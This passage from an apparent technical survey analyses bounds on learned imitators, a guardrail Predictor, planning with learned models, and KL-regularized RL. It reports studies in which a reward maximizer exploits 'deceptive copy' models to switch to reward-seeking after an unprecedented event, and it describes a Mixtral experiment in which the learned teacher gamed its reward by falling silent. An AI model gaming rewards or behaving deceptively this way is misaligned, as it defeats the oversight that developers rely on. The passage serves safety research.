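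### One network that averages over models

A network might also learn to do the averaging itself. Developers train it on many artificial environments sampled from a chosen prior, as in Kosoy's proposal for training a network to abstain, but here the network must predict every next symbol. The Bayes mixture ξ is the predictor with the lowest possible average log loss. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new environment only through the sequence in its context.

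In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on data from universal Turing machines, which are idealized computers that can run any program. They wanted to approximate Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian prediction with the universal prior. They report that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from this data. They also cite earlier studies in which networks trained on particular kinds of data came to perform Bayesian inference.

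A real network only comes close to the mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out what this closeness guarantees. Let ρ be the network's predictions, and let η be the divergence KL(ξ‖ρ) over the entire sequence, measured in bits. It equals the amount by which the network's average loss exceeds the minimum. If the real environment has prior weight w, the network's total expected squared error in that environment is at most about

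1.1 · [ log₂(1/w) + η/w ]

For a network within a hundredth of a bit of the mixture, this gives:

| Prior weight w | Limit for the exact mixture (η = 0) | Limit for the network (η = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 1/1,000 | 11 | 22 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 22 | 11,000 |
| 1/1,000,000,000 | 33 | 11 million |

The term η/w appears because an environment with weight w supplies only a fraction w of the training data, so when w is small, large errors there barely raise the average loss. The exact mixture's bound grows only logarithmically in 1/w, but approximation reintroduces a factor of 1/w.

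Li and Teng prove that the limit is tight up to a constant factor. They take a situation that is certain to arise in the real environment but has probability only q under the mixture, and replace the network's next N predictions with coin tosses. Each replacement adds at most one bit to the loss, and the situation arises in training only with probability q, so the average loss rises by at most qN. If q is one in a million and η is 0.01, N can be 10,000.

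The same allowance would let the network give the demonstrator's action a probability of 2^(−10,000) at a single step in that situation, and so almost certainly do something else. For safety, that one confident error could be worse than 10,000 coin tosses. The average loss would still be within a hundredth of a bit of perfect, so developers who looked only at the average could miss the error.

The bound is much better when the real environment is a random draw from the training prior, because approximation then adds only order η to the expected squared error. Li and Teng also cover the cases between this average and the worst case. If no environment is more than C times as likely in use as in training, the error is at most of order log C + Cη. A single environment of prior weight w is the case C = 1/w, which gives the worst-case bound again.

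The same gap between a single environment and the average limits Kosoy's argument from realizability.

Li and Teng's remedy is to raise the weight of important but rare tasks by adding training data for them. For an imitator, this would mean adding artificial demonstrators who resemble the real one, and the developers would have to know which resemblances matter. Training on a finite sample creates a further problem, because a network has an infinite η if it gives zero probability to an event missing from its sample. For that case, Li and Teng use a weaker measure of closeness and bound only the average error.

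Even if a network copied the mixture's predictions perfectly, they wouldn't be enough for an imitator to work out when to ask for help. Suppose the network gives payment and a hold a probability of 0.5 each. If every plausible model gives those same probabilities, the pessimistic imitator wouldn't query. But the average would also be 0.5 each if one plausible model gave payment a probability of 1 and an equally plausible one gave a hold a probability of 1, and then the imitator would be certain to query.

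### A bound on dangerous predictors

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, July 2026) makes a safety argument for a single trained network, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its developers would train it towards the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset, in which most records have the form "this person claimed X" instead of "X". These labels are meant to keep the network from imitating people's statements and goals. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the chance of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

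The paper measures danger in log-odds, where logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)]. Write P for the posterior, H for the harm and Q for a Predictor. The excess log-odds of harm over the whole deployment is

logit P(H | release Q's answers through the guardrail) − logit P(H | withhold every answer)

or zero if this is negative. A Predictor is dangerous if its excess is above a limit that the designers set.

If the harm has a probability of one in a billion when the system withholds everything and one in a million when it answers, the excess is ln 1000, or about 6.9. A limit on the plain difference in probability would barely restrict this change. However, the definition rounds very small probabilities up to some minimum to keep log-odds finite. With a minimum of one in a million, the excess in this example would be zero.

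The main theorem limits how often training produces a dangerous Predictor. It sorts Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss and uses two quantities:

- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random.
- C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band.

At every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R

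The proof is short. Training moves Predictors from bands with high loss to bands with low loss, but the dangerous share of each band is at most C · R, so the overall share is also at most C · R. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. It is harder to show that C and R are both small.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The argument for a small R concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each misjudgment occurred independently in 1 per cent of Predictors, the share that made all 10,000 misjudgments would be 10^(−20,000).

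An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric one. It treats a Predictor's deviation from the posterior as a vector pointing in a random direction, in a space with roughly one dimension per query. If 100 of a million dimensions matter for the harm, they account on average for one ten-thousandth of the vector's squared length. The chance that they account for at least ten times that share is below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

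Both calculations assume that errors have no common cause. A single rule, such as "this chatbot's messages are safe", would produce all 10,000 misjudgments. Mingard and colleagues found that untrained networks strongly favor simple functions, and a network with this rule may be almost as simple as one without it. If the rule added 20 bits of complexity and each bit halved the share of Predictors that follow it, about one in a million would do so. The paper calls its independence calculation a heuristic, and the appendix acknowledges that harmful deviations can be far more common if they line up with directions that take up a large volume of the space of networks. Christiano and Cohen's dispute about whether deceptive models are simpler than honest ones therefore matters for R as well.

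The restriction to coordinated errors also leaves out cases like the clerk's, where π₃ does harm with a single transfer. Harm that needs only one error gives no reason to expect a small R.

### Whether training makes them more common

The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. The dataset is fixed, the loss measures only the distance from the posterior, and nobody chooses between versions based on what happens after release. The paper expresses this as a symmetry, in which swapping two futures that are equally likely under the prior should not change how training proceeds. Dangerous Predictors could then become more common only by accident, if danger happened to be correlated with something that does affect the optimizer, such as the size of the gradients.

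Mingard and colleagues compared how often training produces a function with how often random parameters would give that function, among networks that fit the training set. C makes the same comparison for dangerous Predictors, among networks with about the same loss. The two frequencies agreed closely in the experiments, which suggests that training doesn't make common functions much more frequent, but dangerous Predictors are supposed to be rare. If training raised their share from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁷, C would be 100,000, and a sample of a million trained networks would probably still contain none.

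Low loss doesn't rule out dangerous Predictors either. The paper requires the guardrail's questions about harm to have a substantial share of the training weight. But that weight is spread over a vast number of questions, so errors on a few rare ones may hardly affect the loss, as in Li and Teng's construction.

### Safety measured by the posterior

The theorem calls a Predictor safe if its answers are safe according to the posterior. Suppose nothing in the dataset suggests that two household chemicals react violently. The posterior then assigns a low probability of harm to an answer that recommends mixing them, and a Predictor that gives this answer counts as safe. The paper acknowledges that its theorems don't settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards, and it excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

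The proof compares the Predictor with the posterior, so it doesn't need realizability. Elsewhere the paper does assume realizability, requiring that some causal model in its class be exactly correct. It supports this by noting that natural language, mathematics and computer code can express every known scientific model. The assumption matters for whether the posterior is right about what is safe. If no model is correct, the posterior may concentrate on something like the reckless model of the clerk, and a Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would make the same errors.

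A separate problem is that the guardrail checks one release at a time, so small increases in risk can accumulate. If each of 10,000 releases raised the log-odds of harm by 0.001 and the increases added up, the total increase would be 10, enough to turn a chance of one in a billion into about one in 45,000. The paper therefore adds the condition that even a perfect copy of the posterior, behind the guardrail, stays within the designers' limit for the whole deployment.

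An appendix gives a simpler result that needs neither C nor R, so it holds even if C is large. As the Predictor converges to the posterior, its excess log-odds of harm converge to the posterior's. The result gives no guarantee for a Predictor whose training stops early.

The parts of the argument have very different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior treats equally likely futures alike | Proved from the definitions |
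| At most C · R of trained Predictors are dangerous | Proved, if C exists |
| R is small | Testable in one direction, since a search could refute it but not confirm it |
| C is small | Partly testable, by checking whether gradients and similar features predict stand-ins for danger |
| Statements keep their intended meaning for the Predictor | Testable with paraphrases, translations and contradictions |
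| The Predictor converges to the posterior | Posited |
| The posterior's own answers stay within the harm limit | Posited, and designers must check or assume it for each deployment |
| Some causal model in the class is exactly correct | Posited |

The paper reports no experiments, and it lists requirements for the data-labelling step without giving an algorithm for it. It does propose testing R by searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors, but a search that found none would prove little. If researchers drew 10,000 random Predictors from a band and none was dangerous, they could be 95 per cent confident that the dangerous share was below 0.03 per cent. Showing that it was below 10⁻¹² would take about three trillion draws. Low-loss bands are also the hardest to sample, because hardly any untrained networks fall into them.

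## What small prediction errors become when a policy chooses its own situations

Li and Teng's bound shows that a network with a tiny average error can be badly wrong in rare environments. It can also be badly wrong in rare situations within a familiar environment. The danger is greater when a system chooses actions for their consequences, because it can then make rare situations common.

Suppose a network predicts the clerk's actions over a working day, and its total KL error, KL(clerk‖network), is at most η. This total is an average over the days she would have. A history that occurs with probability p contributes p times the error over the rest of the day that follows it. No contribution is negative, so

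error after the history ≤ η / p

For η = 0.01 nats, the limits are:

| Probability of the history | Error allowed after it (nats) | Lowest probability the network could give an action she is certain to take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

An allowance of 100 nats does not constrain what the network predicts in rare situations. Suppose that on one day in 10,000 a supplier asks the clerk to pay into a new account, and she always phones to check. The network could be almost certain that she pays at once and still stay within the allowance.

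An imitator that samples its actions from the network's predictions can't make such days common, because a total error of 0.01 nats can raise the probability of an event this rare to about 1 per cent at most. But a system that earns a reward for every payment could write to all the suppliers each morning and ask for new account details. It would then face the situation every day, and its developers could learn nothing about how it behaves from the low average error.

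Tests on the clerk's own days probably wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the chance that she ever reaches a history with more than 1 nat of error still to come is at most 1 per cent.

### Planning with a learned model

In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) works out which guarantees still hold when an agent's decisions determine the situations in which its model has to predict. The paper is about planning agents, not imitators. The agent has a learned model of how the environment responds to actions, and it looks for the policy with the highest expected return under that model.

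The ideal model is a Bayes mixture over environments. In training, a behavior policy chooses the actions, and the learned model's KL divergence from the mixture over a whole episode is at most η. Episodes have a fixed length, and there are finitely many actions and observations. The behavior policy may use only the recorded history. Logs of a human demonstrator can break this condition, for example if the demonstrator acts on an unrecorded phone call.

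Let κ be the largest factor by which a new policy makes any combination of history and next action more likely than it was in training. Suwandi shows that the model's total error under the new policy is at most κη. The bound covers policies that the agent found by planning with the model, but κ can be large for them. A policy that makes a situation certain when it had a 1 in 10,000 chance in training has a κ of at least 10,000, and one that takes an action the training policy never took has an infinite κ.

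The environment may be rare as well. If the real environment has prior weight w, the model's total squared error in it is at most

( √ln(1/w) + √(Γη) )²

where Γ is the largest ratio between the probability of a history and action in the real environment under the new policy and their probability in training. It can be as large as κ/w, so the two kinds of rarity can multiply. Whether they do depends on how much the history reveals. At any given history, the ratio equals the new policy's own factor times the real environment's posterior weight divided by its prior weight. If nothing so far distinguishes the real environment from the others, the second factor is 1 and only the policy's rarity counts.

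With w = 1/1000 and η = 0.01 nats, the limits on squared error are:

| κ | If the environment stays hidden until the last prediction | If the history has fully revealed the environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 34 |
| 100 | 13 | 1,173 |
| 10,000 | 159 | about 102,000 |

The exact mixture's limit is 6.9. Squared error can't exceed 2 per step, so the largest limit matters only in episodes longer than 50,000 steps.

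The penalties can multiply even when the environment is revealed only after the rare action. In Suwandi's three-step counterexample, the agent takes a rare action at the first step, the observation at the second step reveals a rare environment, and the prediction at the third step is wrong. Both penalties apply to that prediction because it follows both the rare action and the evidence of the rare environment.

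The product also arises under priors that aren't contrived. For a mixture over all computable environments, weighted by program length, Suwandi proves that infinitely many environments have excess errors on the order of κη/w. Computable predictors can have errors of this size too, so requiring the learned model to be computable doesn't remove the penalty. Whether limits on running time or the learning method would remove it is an open question.

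### What the errors cost a planner

Prediction errors matter to a planner only if they change its decisions. Suppose the return for an episode lies between 0 and 1. Suwandi bounds the model's error about any policy's expected return by

δ + √(cη/2)

where c is any number of at least 1 and δ is the probability that the policy enters a situation that it makes more than c times as likely as training did. This bound is useful even when κ is infinite. If η is 0.0001 nats and the policy has a 2 per cent chance of entering a situation that it makes more than 100 times as likely, the error is at most about 0.09. Neither term can be dropped.

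Comparing the planner's choice with the best policy requires a bound of this kind for both policies. In one example, the training policy always takes a safe action that succeeds half the time. The model predicts this perfectly, so η is zero. An untried action would succeed nine times in ten, but the model predicts one in ten. The planner therefore chooses the safe action and loses 0.4 in expected return, even though κ for its chosen policy is 1.

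In another example, an episode has 20 yes-or-no actions, and the training policy chooses each by tossing a fair coin. Every sequence earns the reward with probability 1/2, except that answering "no" 20 times earns it with probability 1/4. The model wrongly predicts a probability of 3/4 for that sequence. Since the training policy produces it about once in a million episodes, the mistake adds only about half a millionth of a nat to η. The planner chooses it every time because its predicted return is the highest, and loses a quarter of the possible return.

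This sequence is simple to describe but very rare in the training data, so a prior that favors simple hypotheses doesn't ensure that the data cover simple plans.

### Deciding when to hand over control

One cautious agent is designed to assume that returns could be as low as −L, although real returns lie between 0 and 1. After a run of good returns, the agent rates untested plans poorly because they might lead to the large loss. A mentor takes over when the best expected return the agent can find drops to a threshold. Suwandi examines whether an agent with a learned model would hand over control at the same moments as one with the exact mixture.

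Let b be the largest possible error in the learned model's probability for any event under any policy the agent considers. If planning is exact, the two agents make the same decision whenever the ideal expected return is more than (L + 1)b away from the threshold. A conservative agent can raise its threshold by (L + 1)b to guarantee that it yields whenever the ideal agent would.

With L = 100 and b = 0.01, that margin is 1.01. No return exceeds 1, so the conservative agent would yield control at every decision for any threshold above zero. A smaller L would shrink the margin, but it would also change which plans look risky.

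The value of b also depends on the history so far. After a history of probability p, the error allowance is η/p, and the bound on b is no better than √(η/(2p)). For η = 0.01 nats, this bound reaches 1 at p = 0.005, so the agent has no guarantee in any situation that arises in fewer than one training episode in 200. The agent may well need a mentor most in those situations. Suwandi proves that the factor 1/p is unavoidable if only the average error is known.

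Even if both agents defer to the mentor at the same moments, they may act differently the rest of the time. Suppose two environments are equally likely. Action A gives a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and action B does the reverse. Under the exact mixture, the actions have equal expected reward, and the ideal agent breaks ties in favor of A. The learned model slightly overestimates B's reward, so the agent using it takes B. Neither agent expects a return low enough to call the mentor. If the first environment is the real one, only the agent using the learned model fails, and it fails every time, however close η is to zero. An agent that asks for help at the right moments therefore can't be assumed safe on that basis, though Suwandi notes that the example doesn't refute the cautious design under its own assumptions.

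### What carries over to imitators

An imitator's model predicts the demonstrator's actions, while the model in these theorems predicts the environment's responses. A small error in one doesn't imply a small error in the other, so the results about returns and thresholds don't apply directly to imitators. The η/p limit does apply directly, because it follows from how KL divergence adds up over any sequence.

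A pure imitator is less exposed to its model's errors than a planner because it doesn't search for situations in which the model is wrong. It can still drift into them through its own mistakes, but the total error limits how often this happens. For the clerk's imitator, the 1 per cent limit covers a whole day.

An imitator that acts in a single unending episode has no such fixed limit. Suwandi proves that no computable predictor can keep its total divergence from a mixture over all computable sequences bounded forever. The proof constructs a sequence in which each symbol is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability, up to a small tolerance, so the predictor never gives the correct symbol a probability above 5/8. If this sequence has a prior weight of one in a million, the total divergence is at least 4 nats after ten million steps and keeps growing.

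Limited memory also puts a lower bound on η. If the second of two symbols always repeats a random first symbol, a predictor that no longer has the first in memory loses one bit, however long it trains. A language model imitating the clerk would have the same problem with an instruction that had dropped out of its context.

More varied training data can lower κ. If the developers let the new policy run in 1 per cent of the training episodes, its κ is at most 100. Adding more tasks without adding new ways of acting in them doesn't help. DAgger follows a similar principle. It collects data in situations that the imitator's own actions produced, but the data are the demonstrator's action labels, not the environment's responses.

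The exact pessimistic imitator avoids the problem with the two equally rated actions because the minimum that determines when it queries also caps the probability of each action it takes. An approximate version would need accurate predictions from every model in the top set at the step where those models first disagree. Such a step can be very rare in the training data, so a low average error wouldn't guarantee accurate predictions there.

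### An imitator with a search for reward added

Developers of language models routinely use imitation to train a base policy that predicts text, then use reinforcement learning to raise a reward, with a penalty or limit on KL(new policy‖base policy). Safety requires the KL arguments to be in this order, because making an event certain when the base policy gives it probability q then requires a divergence of at least ln(1/q) nats. Under a limit of 10 nats, the new policy can't make certain anything the base policy does less than once in 22,026 times.

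The limit is reassuring if the base policy is the trusted human. Cohen and colleagues show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the limit can fail if the base policy is a Bayesian imitation of that human.

Their first observation takes a few lines to prove. Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, under which two things that are both close to a third must be fairly close to each other. KL divergence doesn't. Suppose the clerk never wires money to a stranger, the base policy does so with probability 0.005, and the new policy is identical to the base policy. Then:

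- KL(new‖base) = 0
- KL(clerk‖base) = −ln 0.995 ≈ 0.005
- KL(new‖clerk) = ∞

The same construction works for any positive bound on the first two divergences. If they must stay below ε, the base policy can make the transfer with probability ε/2.

This example needs only a base policy that is slightly wrong. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem covers a reward maximizer that deliberately exploits the errors of an ideal Bayesian imitator. Its hypothesis class contains all programs that compute probabilities for the next action, and weights halve for each extra bit of length. Let E be an event that has not yet happened, such as the first invoice in a foreign currency. When E happens, there is a policy that

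- earns a return as close to the maximum as desired, by the mixture's own estimate
- has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits over its entire remaining life.

Here Δ is a constant plus the combined length of the shortest programs for the reward function, E, and a number that sets how good the policy has to be. The constant covers the code for a search over plans, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements, and doesn't depend on how long the policy runs.

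The proof reuses the construction of deceptive models:

1. Take any model in the class and write a second program that copies it until E happens, then maximizes reward. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so it has at least 2^(−Δ) of the first one's prior weight.
2. Until E happens, the ratio of their weights stays the same, as with any deceptive copy.
3. Since every model has such a copy, the copies together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the posterior when E happens.
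4. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of later actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward maximizer gives it. Taking logarithms limits the divergence to Δ bits.

Step 4 is dominance, the property that produced the log(1/w) bound, with the reward maximizer in place of the true demonstrator.

If Δ is 20 bits, an imitator that samples from the mixture has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of turning into the reward maximizer through these copies. A policy with a KL budget of 14 nats can follow the imitator until E happens, which uses none of the budget. It can then turn into the reward maximizer with certainty and continue for a billion steps without increasing the KL divergence any further.

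Cohen and Hutter's argument that advanced imitators are probably safe doesn't extend to a reward maximizer that uses an imitator as its base policy. A one-in-a-million possibility may be harmless in an imitator that samples its actions, but a reward maximizer can seek that possibility out.

The theorem does not establish whether a near-maximal return is harmful. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward only approximates what people want, in which case maximizing it tends to have bad results. They also argue that a sufficiently capable agent could get the highest reward by taking control of the process that provides it.

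The theorem does not provide such a policy for budgets below Δ bits, but the budget has to cover the agent's whole lifetime. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the policy would use at most 693 nats, and a budget of only 0.001 nats per action would exceed that total within 700,000 actions.

### Realizability and more data don't help

The failure happens even under realizability. Suppose the model class contains the true demonstrator and copies of her that switch to maximizing reward. The copies together have a millionth of the posterior weight, and the true model has the rest. The imitator is then excellent by any ordinary measure, yet the reward maximizer's divergence from it is at most 14 nats. If the base policy were the demonstrator herself, that divergence would be infinite whenever the reward maximizer did something she would never do.

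The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data matters only because it leaves fewer simple events that have yet to happen, so the agent may have to wait for a more complicated one. Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect is extremely weak, because the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity.

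Their proof uses the arrival of a particular time step as the event. The event "step ten billion" has a very short description and remains unprecedented for the first 9,999,999,999 steps. Some later step always has a short description, although it may lie beyond the agent's lifetime. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

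Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence can make matters worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Under a limit of 0.01, a reward maximizer can move 1 per cent of the probability from other behavior to whatever earns the most, even if the base policy would never do it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximize expected return become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted human. A finite KL limit at least guarantees that whatever is impossible under the base policy stays impossible.

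### The teacher who stopped replying

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral continued a conversation between a teacher and a student, writing the student's lines while a reinforcement learner wrote the teacher's. A separate model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the learner's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

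Mixtral also served as the base policy. The usual method, a fixed penalty per token, had proved hard to tune. Once the learner found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped all learning. The researchers instead built a policy that tracked a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and shorter turns leave room for more of them. The teacher used most of the budget early, to produce the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing it took little of the budget. The teacher also used some of the budget on a one-time switch from double to single spacing, which fitted more turns into the conversation. With 10 nats, it couldn't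 stay completely silent, but it used nearly all of the budget on saying less.

GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

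The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The 10-nat policy is within 10 nats of Mixtral, but if they are right, it is more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral learned to predict.

The researchers also doubled the length of the conversations without changing either divergence budget, which halved the average allowance per token. Empty replies stayed about as common under the smaller budget and became more common under the larger one. Once the learner has used the divergence needed to switch to a new behavior, a longer conversation mostly means more of that behavior. The researchers advise developers to watch total divergence rather than divergence per token.

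The experiment supports the claim that a learner can push an imitator into simple behavior that people wouldn't show while diverging little from the imitator, but it doesn't confirm the whole theorem. Silence is simple, but not because it maximizes the reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether near-optimal policies are simple in general. The learner also didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and its condescending silence was far from catastrophic. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian mixture either, though its training minimizes the same divergence.

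The evidence comes from seven training runs with one base model, Mixtral, and one kind of conversation. The researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because its learner earned much less reward than the others. Excluding that run may make the effect of the smaller budget look larger than it typically is. Mixtral was close to the state of the art in 2024 but no longer is, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated the experiment on a newer model. Cohen and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the work in July 2025.

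A reader on the forum LessWrong compared Cohen and colleagues' result to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In both cases, an optimizer finds the worst point within a small allowed distance. The reader suggested checking the output at several scales, because a conversation that looks normal token by token may look strange in summary, but nobody in the discussion reported trying this.

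### A pessimistic base policy

Cohen and colleagues propose to keep the KL limit but to use the pessimistic imitator as the base policy. The proof that this works is short. While the true demonstrator is in the top set, the pessimistic imitator gives each action at most her probability for it. In KL(π‖base), the base policy's probability is in the denominator, so lowering it can only raise the total. It follows that

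KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖demonstrator)

Any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within b nats of the demonstrator herself.

In the original version, the Bayes mixture gives the transfer to a stranger a probability of 2/7 at the clerk's hundredth invoice. With this mixture as the base policy, a reward maximizer can make the transfer with certainty on a budget of ln(7/2), or 1.25 nats. With the pessimistic imitator as the base policy, no finite budget allows the transfer, because π₁ gives it zero probability and so the imitator does too.

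It also gives paying and holding zero probability at that step, because π₃ does. No action fits the optimizer's budget, so the optimizer needs a way to decline to act, ideally by asking the clerk. Cohen and colleagues suggest assigning zero value to an unfinished episode, so that the optimizer acts whenever its budget allows. They are encouraged by the theorem that queries become rare, but that theorem covers the pessimistic imitator itself, not an optimizer that uses it as a base policy.

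The remedy depends on realizability, even though realizability doesn't prevent the original failure. The true demonstrator has to be in the top set, so she needs positive prior weight w, and α has to be well below w. If π₃ had a million times the weight of π₁ and α were 10⁻⁵, the top set would contain only π₃. At the hundredth invoice, the transfer would then carry no penalty, and paying the invoice would be forbidden.

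Misspecification also does more damage to a reward maximizer than to a pure imitator. Once the reckless model of the clerk is the only one left in the top set, an imitator wires money for one invoice in fifty, but a reward maximizer with a budget of 4 nats can wire it with certainty for whichever invoice is worth the most.

Another objection is that a system limited to what a person might do may be unable to do what people can't. A LessWrong reader raised this, and someone replied that past rewards can't always be extended to new situations either. The response was that rewards still extend further than behavior does, since one might gladly reward a system for curing malaria even if it took some steps a person wouldn't take. Cohen and colleagues accept that the limit could hinder superhuman performance, and claim only that it allows results that are "non-catastrophic" and somewhat better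 than human.

The pessimistic imitator was intractable in 2024, so the remedy went untested, and no tractable version seems to have appeared since. Some researchers have made the reward pessimistic instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trained on people's judgments supplies the reward. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better under a KL limit than without one, while those trained with a pessimistic one did better without the limit. This approach is practical today, but it protects against overrated actions only where the reward model is pessimistic enough, and the inequality that ties a policy to the demonstrator doesn't apply to it.
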